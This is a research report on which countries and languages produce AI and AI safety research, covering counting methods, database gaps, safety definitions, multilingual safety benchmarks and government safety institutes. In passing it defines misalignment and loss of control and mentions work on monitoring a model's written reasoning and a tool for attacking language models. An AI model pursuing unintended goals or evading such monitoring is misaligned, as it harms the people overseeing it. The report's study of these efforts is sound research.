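# Where AI and AI safety research is done, in which languages, and whose harms it studies

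## How research output and harms are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds and studies systems that do things that normally require human intelligence, and AI safety research tries to keep those systems from causing harm. A few countries publish most of this research in both fields, and safety researchers work mostly in English. People in the field disagree about how much this skews which harms researchers study. Much of the disagreement rests on counts, and every count depends on conventions about who gets credit for a paper and what "safety" covers.

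People in Singapore write in Singlish, an English-based creole, and in Tamil, often on the same platforms. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 test sets, reports that WildGuard, a model that flags harmful text, has an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged; 100% is perfect. "Majority World" is another name for the Global South.) WildGuard will probably miss threats in Tamil that it would often catch in Singlish.

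Tamil is still better served than many languages, because a team in Singapore built a safety benchmark that covers it. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of texts for measuring how often a model produces or misses harmful content. Mustafa and Wu found almost no such benchmarks for Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas or much of sub-Saharan Africa. When a detector misses threats in English, many people complain and researchers can use existing prompts to reproduce the fault. Without a test set in a language, researchers have no score that would show the same failure and no result to publish.

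### Crediting a paper to a country

Most country figures in this field come from affiliation counting, which credits a paper to every country where one of its authors' institutions is located. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution. The paper counts once for the United States and once for China.

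The main alternative, fractional counting, splits one credit among a paper's authors, so the same paper gives the United States two thirds of a credit and China one third. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a paper with three American authors and one British author gives the United States 0.75 of a credit and the United Kingdom 0.25. Fractional shares add up to the number of papers in the world, while affiliation counts add up to more. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, the ten places on the chart have 155 credits in total.

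An affiliation count shows how many papers a country contributed to, while a fractional count better reflects how much of the work it did. The two counts differ most for countries whose researchers mostly join foreign teams. The choice of count also affects citation scores, because papers with authors in several countries are cited more on average. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) documents other methods, and many studies never explain their choice.

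Affiliation counting assigns papers to countries by where researchers work, regardless of their nationality or native language. The *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives the example of an imaginary researcher, Jane Smith. The articles she writes at the University of Texas count for the United States, and if she moves to the University of Tokyo, her later articles count for Japan, even if she grew up in Chicago. Stanford HAI also credits every country in which a single author holds a post, so a paper by a professor with posts in two countries counts for both.

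### What the databases hold

The *AI Index* takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free database that a nonprofit launched in 2022 as an open alternative to two subscription services, Scopus and Web of Science. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, put its size at 271.3 million works, including journal articles, datasets and library guides. Many of the records come from a catalogue that Microsoft has since closed, and others from Crossref, the agency that registers permanent identifiers for publications. Crossref does not clean the data that publishers deposit, so any gaps in it carry over to OpenAlex.

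OpenAlex's broader coverage is useful for regions that the subscription services neglect. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found 1,055,096 papers from African journals in OpenAlex, compared with 392,625 in Scopus and 357,879 in Web of Science.

Stanford HAI counts only English-language AI publications. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. Both therefore omit work that appears only in Chinese. The English-language filter also lets in some papers written in other languages, because OpenAlex infers a paper's language from its abstract or title, not its full text. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) checked thousands of articles by hand and estimated, in *Evaluating the Linguistic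 Coverage of OpenAlex*, that the database labels about 5.5 million Chinese papers as English.

*Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) finds that changes in coverage and mislabelled languages distort OpenAlex's record of China's research output. From 2003 to 2011, about 60 to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest bibliographic database, but by 2016 almost none did. In a sample of these papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese. As a result, OpenAlex shows China's English-language output drawing level with that of the United States in 2011 and then collapsing, while Scopus and Web of Science show steady growth throughout. The three databases nearly agree from 2016, so recent Chinese shares are more reliable than trends that begin before that year.

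Missing affiliations probably distort country shares even more. Borrego and Urbano cite an estimate that over 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of their institutional data. In Stanford HAI's figures, the share of papers whose authors' country is unknown rose to 39.3% in 2024, more than any single country's share. Stanford HAI attributes the jump to changes in metadata coverage. A country with 18% of all papers has about 30% of the papers whose country is known (18 divided by 60.7). When the unknown share rises, a country's share of all papers can fall even if its researchers publish no less.

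Rescaling in this way assumes that the gaps fall evenly across countries, and they probably do not. OpenAlex finds a country by matching an author's affiliation line to a register of institutions, and where that fails it runs the raw text through a mapping service. The share of papers with country data varies with the set of papers examined. In *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), it was 95.2% for papers on the shortest paths from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent, but only 70.4% for all papers with a link to patents. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck found fuller records for papers in African journals when Scopus or Web of Science also held them. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) calls for repairs above all for countries and institutions that have been less visible. I infer that papers without country data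 likely include a disproportionate number from places that the older databases ignored, but I can't infer how large the imbalance is. Rich countries have gaps too. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found papers in leading journals for which OpenAlex had no affiliation text.

### What citations measure

Citations measure a paper's influence on other research, but a harm can seriously affect people whom few researchers write about. A good hate-speech test set for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, is likely to get few citations because few people work on Bodo. OpenAlex adds another bias by dropping references to documents it does not index. Borrego and Urbano show an article whose nine references had been reduced to five, and the missing ones included three US Department of Education publications.

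Country rankings depend on how research output is measured. On ETO's *AI safety* page, Germany has more safety articles than the United Kingdom for 2019 to 2024, but the United Kingdom has more among the most-cited tenth. Singapore is in the top ten countries for these highly cited articles but not for safety articles overall.

### What counts as AI safety

The counts also depend on how the field is defined. ETO wrote its own definition because there was no authoritative one. It covers work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few bad side effects, when people use them in real conditions. This includes research on robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, testing, monitoring, and the alignment of AI with human intentions. It is AI safety in the broad sense, meaning research on any unintended or harmful behaviour of AI. The definition leaves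 out most work on privacy and public policy. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier on their labels to sort the rest of the database, so its totals are estimates.

In the narrow sense, AI safety means research on misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of conference abstracts, uses this sense because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety policies. The study distinguishes it from AI ethics, which is research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

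The measured size of the field depends heavily on the definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used the broad definition and counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a narrower one and counted 2,328 for 2019 to 2026 at three large machine-learning conferences. Part of that difference comes from the pool of papers, because conference counts miss the workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts in which much narrow safety work appears. But the definition also changes the balance between fields, even at largely the same conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted robustness and explainability as safety and found about as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found roughly half as many.

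A country's rank can also depend on how broadly safety is defined. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten firms with the most safety articles in ETO's data, but it probably would not be in the top ten for research on loss of control. A country whose engineers test the reliability of industrial systems may likewise rank high under the broad definition and very low under the narrow one.

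Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a still wider definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, including work on bias and privacy. The label matters, they say, because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and which researchers politicians treat as experts. Roytburg and Miller found that collaboration does largely follow the divide between safety and ethics, with 83.1% of collaborations joining researchers from the same camp.

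### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, few test sets or few research groups, however many people speak it. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, and researchers commonly class it as low-resource. Mustafa and Wu separate three kinds of shortage that the label runs together:

- Data scarcity is a lack of text on which to train models. Researchers usually gauge it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or by its number of Wikipedia articles.
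- Evaluation scarcity is a lack of benchmarks designed for the language.
- Institutional scarcity is a lack of research infrastructure, of people to label data, and of speakers with a say in how benchmarks are built.

Bengali is labelled a low-resource language, but it has at least two safety test sets of its own, which is more than many languages have. One of them, BengaliMoralBench, consists of 3,000 items that 30 Bengali speakers wrote by hand. Researchers call such material native-authored, as opposed to translated from English. Institutions and funding often determine whether anyone can remedy a language's shortage of data or test sets. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

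Low-resource languages are also less common in safety tests than in tests of general ability. They are the main target of 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the review includes the capability benchmarks as methodological reference points, but it suggests that a shortage of text is not the only obstacle to safety testing in these languages.

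Researchers who work on these languages report much the same. In the survey behind *Building Better* (2024), 78% named scarce data as a limitation, and respondents linked a lack of funding to the low prestige of some languages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) puts social and political conditions at the top of its scheme because they shape everything below them. For example, little text exists in a language that schools, governments and the media do not use. On this view, a language can stop being low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) suggests that Arabic may already have done so.

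### Place, language and harm

Affiliation counts record where researchers work, not which languages or whose harms they study. A Tamil speaker at a Toronto laboratory who tests chatbots in English adds a paper to Canada's total, but readers cannot tell her language or her subject from that total. The English-only filter selects papers written in English, whatever languages the research covers, so it includes Mustafa and Wu's article although most of the benchmarks they review concern other languages.

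Work in a language does not guarantee attention to the harms its speakers face. CultureGuard, a dataset of 386,000 samples, adapts English material, for example by replacing the US Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, and then machine-translates the result. Its list of harms remains Western. IndoSafety, by contrast, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy, though it is debatable whether talk of separatism harms Indonesians or mainly troubles their government. A tally of multilingual safety work would count both datasets equally.

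Research on English, the best-studied language, can also be about harms to a minority. Several studies that Silva and Oduro collected found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro warn that the communities an abstract names depend on how authors present their work, and may not be the people whom the work ultimately affects. A better defence against misuse could protect Bengali speakers without mentioning them, provided that it works in Bengali.

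## Which countries publish AI and AI safety research

Chinese institutions publish the most AI papers, and American institutions publish the most AI safety papers. Both rankings rest on English-language databases with large gaps. The order of the leading countries is fairly reliable, but the published percentages are often far off. For example, the reported American share of safety papers recently fell by nine percentage points, mostly because of changes to the data.

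### AI papers in 2024

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. China had 17.8% of them, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. All other countries together had 17.1%. The authors' country is unknown for the remaining 39.3%.

The regional breakdown is more uneven. East Asia and the Pacific had 26.4% of publications, Europe and Central Asia 13.5%, South Asia 8.3% and North America 8.2%. The Middle East and North Africa, which includes Iran and Israel as well as the Arab countries, had 4.27%. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.21% and Sub-Saharan Africa 0.83%. In this version, 37.3% of papers have no known region.

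Both sets of shares add up to 100%, although affiliation counts normally add up to more. Stanford HAI probably divided by the number of credits rather than the number of papers. If so, the share of papers with at least one author in China is a little above 17.8%.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), a separate count, also finds that China's lead over the United States has grown sharply since 2020. It finds that Indian researchers wrote about 10% of AI publications in 2025. In 2000, the 27 countries of today's European Union had 29.5% of the world's AI publications, and Japan was one of the largest publishers until its share declined in the 2010s. The same count puts China ahead of the United States from 2006 to 2016, but that earlier lead is less reliable because mislabelled Chinese-language papers distort at least one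 major database for much of that period.

### The papers without a country

Stanford HAI attributes the jump in unknown papers to metadata. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) documents a similar loss of affiliation data in 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had a recorded institution, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. In the version released that November, the figures were 84% and 54%.

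Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, contributed most to the loss. The November version has an institution for only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles. Wiley's coverage held steady, and Wiley passes its authors' affiliations to Crossref, which Elsevier and Springer Nature do not do. Jahn also suspects technical faults at OpenAlex, and warns users of a dashboard built on the database not to rely on its data from 2024 onwards, the year of Stanford HAI's latest figures. Jahn's sample covers journals in all subjects, and journals published only about 124,000 of that year's AI papers, so the loss in the sample can't account for the whole 39.3%. But the differences between publishers suggest that the new gaps depend more on a paper's publisher than on its authors.

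The simplest correction is to leave out the AI papers whose country is unknown. China then has about 29% of the rest (17.76 ÷ 60.75), Europe 18.2%, India 12.4% and the United States 12.0%. If Chinese authors publish in Elsevier journals more often than other authors, 29% is too low.

China's true share is 17.8% if none of the papers whose country is unknown are Chinese, and 57% if all of them are. Its lead of 10.5 percentage points over the United States would still be hard to overturn. If China has 29% of the unknown papers, as it does of the known ones, the United States would need 56% of them to draw level, but it has only 12% of the known ones.

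The same reasoning works for Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 15% of the world's people and 0.83% of the AI papers. For its share of papers to reach 15%, 38% of the unknown papers would have to come from the region ((15 − 0.83) ÷ 37.33). The whole continent has about 19% of the world's people. For its share of papers to match, at least 37% of the unknown papers would have to be African, even on the unrealistic assumption that every paper from the Middle East and North Africa is North African.

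Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 1.3% of papers with a known region. For its share of all papers to match its share of the world's population, papers with no known region would have to be almost 30 times as likely to come from there as the others. They probably are somewhat more likely to, because OpenAlex has thinner records for African journals that the subscription databases leave out. But if they were three times as likely, the region's share would still be only about 2.3%. Latin America has about 8% of the world's people, and 18% of the papers with no known region would have to come from there for its share to match. Population is a crude yardstick because poor countries aren't expected to publish as much per head as rich ones, but missing metadata can't explain gaps of this size.

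### Why some reports give China 23.2%

Some press reports of the 2026 *AI Index* give China a larger share. For example, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credits Chinese researchers with 23.2% of global AI publications and 20.6% of citations. The citation figure is the 2024 one from the new edition, but the publication figure is not. It is almost certainly China's share for 2023, from the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

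The two editions put China's share of AI papers at 23.2% in 2023 and 17.8% in 2024, but missing affiliations are a much more likely cause of the drop than a slump in Chinese research. Stanford HAI reports that total output grew 6.3% in 2024, so the 2023 total was about 243,000 papers. China's output would then have fallen from about 56,000 papers to about 46,000, which is hard to believe in a year when the world total rose by 15,000. The US share of papers also fell, by three points, while its share of citations barely changed (13.0% to 12.6%).

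Neither figure is directly comparable with the 29%, because both leave the unknown papers in the total.

### Citations and the top 100

China also leads in citations, but by a smaller margin than in publications. In 2024 Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. Europe and the United States each have a citation share about 1.7 times their publication share, while China's is about 1.2 times. So the average Chinese paper is cited less than the average American or European one, though still more than the average paper in the database. Papers whose country is unknown probably inflate all three ratios, since they make up 39% of publications and presumably a smaller share of citations.

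The gap between the United States and China is narrowing in Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024. China contributed to 33 in 2021 and 41 in 2024, with most of the rise in the last year. Hong Kong, which is counted separately, had 15 in 2024. Australia rose from 2 to 14 in one year, which shows how noisy such a short list is. India publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States but contributed to only 4 of the 100. No African, Latin American or Middle Eastern country is among the ten on Stanford HAI's chart.

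Publication counts also miss the work that companies don't publish. Companies produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025 but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. American organisations released 50 of the notable 2025 models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Paper counts therefore understate the importance of countries whose companies publish little, and this affects the United States more than most.

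### Safety papers

The most systematic country figures on AI safety research come from ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a 2026 update that changed the years covered from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024. The counts use the broad definition of AI safety. The American and Chinese figures both imply a world total of about 56,000 articles.

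| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Portion of the country's articles in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
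| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten on the ETO page, with 931 to 1,159 articles each. The total includes articles with no recorded affiliation, which count for no country, so all of these shares are somewhat too low.

The United States and China are almost equal in the last column, which divides the fifth by the second, even though American safety articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5. For this measure, ETO picks the most-cited tenth separately for each year, so an article is compared only with others of the same age. Chinese output has grown much faster, so Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations, which probably explains a good part of the difference in averages.

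India's articles average 13 citations, and few are among the most-cited tenth. Its output grew 1,481%, but from a very small base. Assuming steady growth, India published about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024, which would put it ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom in 2024. The same assumption gives the United States about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, and China about 460 and 2,130. Real growth is uneven, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the United States and China were closer by 2024 than their six-year totals show.

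ETO's classifier also makes mistakes. In ETO's tests, 73% of the articles it flagged were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles. Correcting for both errors would lower the total from 56,000 to about 51,000. The errors would distort a country's share only if the classifier made more mistakes with some countries' papers than with others'. Researchers can also disagree about which articles fit the definition. When a second group relabelled 256 articles by hand, their labels matched the original ones only 75% of the time.

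### Did the American share really fall?

ETO has published these figures three times, and the American share has dropped by nine or ten points each time.

| Years covered | Safety articles | United States | China | United States, most-cited tenth | China, most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
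| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Taken at face value, the table shows that the United States' share of the field fell by almost half in two years and that China's share did not grow.

The counts rule this out. In the second release, 30% of 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles, while the third release has 11,829. Both releases cover 2019 to 2023, but the second also includes 2018 and the third includes 2024. For the total to fall by about 1,700, American researchers would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO's growth figure has American output 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Both could be true only if American output was unusually high in 2018 and collapsed in 2019. Nothing else in the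 data shows that pattern, and the field as a whole grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023.

The likely cause is that ETO changed its method in October 2025, when it updated its data sources and the model that matches authors to organisations. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. If so, the old 40% and 30% were too high. The new data may also have lost some American affiliations, since OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, had begun to lose them by then. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. ETO also warns that its most recent two years may be materially incomplete, which would lower the 2024 count for every country.

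The American share of safety papers has still declined, though probably by much less than 19 points in two years. Within a single release, which uses one method throughout, China's output grew more than five times as fast as America's. Missing metadata could produce that pattern only if it affected American papers far more than Chinese ones. The older releases are a poor guide to how large the American share was.

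ETO's first two releases both estimated that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. In the latest data, the share appears to be a little under 3%. ETO estimates that nearly 200,000 articles cover AI in medicine, roughly a tenth of all English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, compared with 56,000 on safety. The share is higher at leading conferences, even with a narrower definition of safety. Silva and Oduro found that it rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Safety has probably grown faster at elite machine-learning conferences than in the much larger body of journals and smaller meetings.

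### China's place in safety publishing

China ranks second in AI safety research, although it leads in AI papers overall. Comparing fields within the same ETO release avoids most of the data problems, because the same gaps and English-only filter apply to each field. Chinese institutions contributed to 19% of articles on autonomous systems and 15% of those on AI in medicine, but only 12% of those on safety. The American shares were 18%, 21% and 21%, respectively. Each country's share of the most-cited articles on autonomous systems is about 26%, but in safety the American share is 30% and the Chinese share is 16%.

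The pattern is similar among institutions. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that the five largest producers of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were all Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with nearly 20,000. In AI safety, Carnegie Mellon University is the largest producer, with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The rest of the top ten are MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Google, Georgia Tech, the Technical University of Munich and Microsoft. Tsinghua ranks first in highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's articles average more than twice as many citations.

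Six of the ten companies with the most safety articles are American and three (Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) are Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic, both prominent in safety in the narrow sense, are not on the list. ETO's broad count favours large firms with many engineers working on reliability, and it misses work that never appears in a journal, at a conference or on a preprint server.

Narrow safety work is a small part of China's AI safety research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing group Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, or about 180 a year, over the six months before it appeared. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. ETO's broad count for China averages about 1,100 papers a year over the period it covers, and more in recent years. Concordia AI's count is more than two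 years old, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026.

None of these country totals includes work that appears only in Chinese. Including it could only widen China's lead in AI as a whole, but it might change the ranking in safety. China would need about 5,060 more safety articles to match the American total for 2019 to 2024, or three articles in Chinese for every four of its articles that ETO already counts. That is a lot, but no published count rules it out.

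### What survives the corrections

China publishes the most AI papers, and this is about as certain as any finding in this data. The United States leads in English-language safety papers over the whole period, but its lead was narrow by 2024 and might disappear if Chinese-language papers were counted. Its lead in highly cited safety papers is more certain, because it has almost twice as many as China.

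The regions with the fewest articles still have few after every correction. Apart from China and India, all the countries in ETO's top ten for safety are rich, and the same is true of its top ten for highly cited articles. The tenth country, Japan, has 931 articles, so no country in Africa, Latin America or the Arab world can have more than that, which is under 2% of the total. Some work from these regions is probably uncounted because affiliations are missing, but the population calculation above suggests that the uncounted work would have to be implausibly large to close the gap.

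Research is also concentrated when each paper is assigned to only one country. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined papers on bias in AI, a subject closer to AI ethics than to AI safety, and assigned each paper to its first author's country. The United States had 337 papers, or 48.7% of the total, followed by China with 51, the United Kingdom with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20.

The study also calculates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where every country publishes the same amount, to 1, where one country publishes everything. It is 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one paper, and would rise to about 0.94 if the other members of the United Nations were included as zeros. By these counts, the United States has an even larger share of research on who is harmed by biased AI than of safety research, and the study found no papers on these harms from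 most countries.

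## Where safety researchers, institutes and training programmes are

Nobody has published a sound count of safety researchers by country, though one would capture the unpublished work that paper counts miss. In the available lists, specialist safety organisations are clustered in the United States and the United Kingdom. Government institutes are a little more widely spread, and Africa and Latin America have very little permanent capacity of either kind.

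### Head counts

The most detailed dated count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from September 2025. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety, mostly in the narrow sense.

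The post lists all these organisations in its tables but does not sort them by country. If we assign each active technical group to the country of its headquarters, the United States has about 58% of the technical staff and the United Kingdom 23%. China has four policy bodies and one technical group, a ten-person team at Peking University. No organisation in either table has its headquarters in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or an Arab country.

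These shares are rough. The technical table has two entries for Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, one with 10 staff and the other with 40. The tally also places all of Google DeepMind's listed safety staff in London, though some work in California. The first copy of the post lists 45 policy organisations and a second copy lists 49. A researcher at one of these organisations, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, replied that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

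Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. Another reader, a technical safety researcher at a university, objected that the post counts only people employed by organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He suggested searching Chinese research institutes for missing groups. Concordia AI counted eleven Chinese groups in 2024, but the post's technical table lists one. By another count, 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most people who write safety papers therefore probably work outside the organisations on such lists, and nobody has counted them by country.

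In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, California, tried to improve on this by finding every safety organisation and estimating its staff and spending, almost entirely from public information. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's notes on the work, describes several difficulties in counting staff. One man was listed in senior positions at four organisations, other organisations spend only part of their effort on AI, and contractors don't appear on staff pages. The notes also describe the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network with no staff, while the 2025 post lists ten. MATS planned to publish the full results later in the year.

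Company staff are even harder to count. In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. According to the MATS contractor, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company xAI have practically no safety teams, so a country can have a leading AI company and gain few safety researchers from it.

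The main training programmes are in the same places as the jobs. The 2025 post lists 20 staff at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre, both in Berkeley, and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety. GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, accepted its largest group of year-long visitors in 2025 and opened an office in London. Its alumni that year joined employers including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it plans to expand in Washington. Graduates from other countries can return home, but these programmes' contacts are mostly with employers in the US and UK.

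### Government institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, the American institute founded an international network of such bodies, to which ten governments now belong, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten after the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

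Some governments outside the network have institutes too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 reprinted in The Indian Express, names India and China. Germany's National Security Council has since decided to create an institute on the British model, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* includes Brazil and Israel in a second wave of institutes, but some of these have only been announced.

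Few institutes publish their staff numbers or budgets. The British and American figures below come mainly from the New York Times report and from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Most of the other figures are less reliable because they come from veda.ng (2026), a personal website that compared the institutes in August 2026.

| Government | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
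| United Kingdom | about 100 | £360 million in total, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| European Union (AI Office) | more than 125, not all on safety | €46.5 million to set up in 2024 |
| United States | no figure | about $10–15 million for 2026 |
| Japan | about 23 | no figure |
| Singapore | no figure | about S$10 million a year |
| Canada | no figure | C$50 million pledged in 2024 |
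| Australia, France, Kenya, South Korea | no figure | no figure |
| India (outside the network) | no figure | at most ₹205 million |

The British total covers several years and the American figure covers one, so they are not directly comparable. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put British spending at about £50 million a year and most other institutes' budgets at around $10 million, according to veda.ng. On those figures the British institute spends roughly four to seven times as much as its American counterpart. The European office has more staff and, since August 2026, the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models, while the British institute cannot force a company to do anything.

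South Asia has one institute, in India. Kenya is the only African member of the network, but membership does not show that it has a working laboratory. Latin America has no operating institute and no member of the network. No Arab country belongs to the network, and neither the New York Times nor All Tech Is Human lists one among the countries with an institute.

### Capacity outside the main centres

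India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to build up the country's AI industry. The government's IndiaAI portal describes it as a "hub and spoke" body that works through universities, startups and ministries and aims for approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world". It pays for projects at other institutions, and in October 2025 the government chose five from more than 400 proposals, according to LatestLY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection*. Three detect deepfakes or forgeries. One tests the language models behind farming chatbots for gender bias, and the last, from the company Globals ITES and a public technical institute in Dharwad, builds a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses.

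About one proposal in eighty succeeded, so more Indian groups want to do this work than the government funds, though many of the proposals may have been weak. Money is short, and the only sum veda.ng could match to the institute is the ₹205 million for the mission's safety pillar, which is 0.2% of the mission's planned budget. The government awarded about fifty times as much to BharatGen, a consortium that builds Indian language models, according to Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects*. The mission as a whole is also spending less than planned. The government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set aside ₹10 billion for the next year, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

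Singapore has a much steadier base. Its institute grew out of Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which received US$37 million to start in 2022, according to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Singapore also hosts international meetings on safety research, and its institute wrote the network's 2026 discussion of how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

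Kenya was a founding member of the network and its first African member. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* says Kenya was represented by Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, so it joined through a diplomat rather than a testing laboratory. Much of Kenya's AI policy is still unfinished. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists a draft AI policy, a draft data policy and an AI bill, all from 2026. There is also interest in the universities. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a September 2026 meeting at Daystar University where officials and academics discussed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

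The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub is probably the largest group in Latin America working on catastrophic risks from AI. It has a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires, teaches courses with the British training organisation BlueDot, and runs workshops where members reproduce recent safety papers in code. It also offers six-month scholarships that include a mentor and a stipend. Its members have published on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on using debates between AI systems to help humans supervise them. Much of this work began at Apart Research hackathons, and some papers have co-authors abroad.

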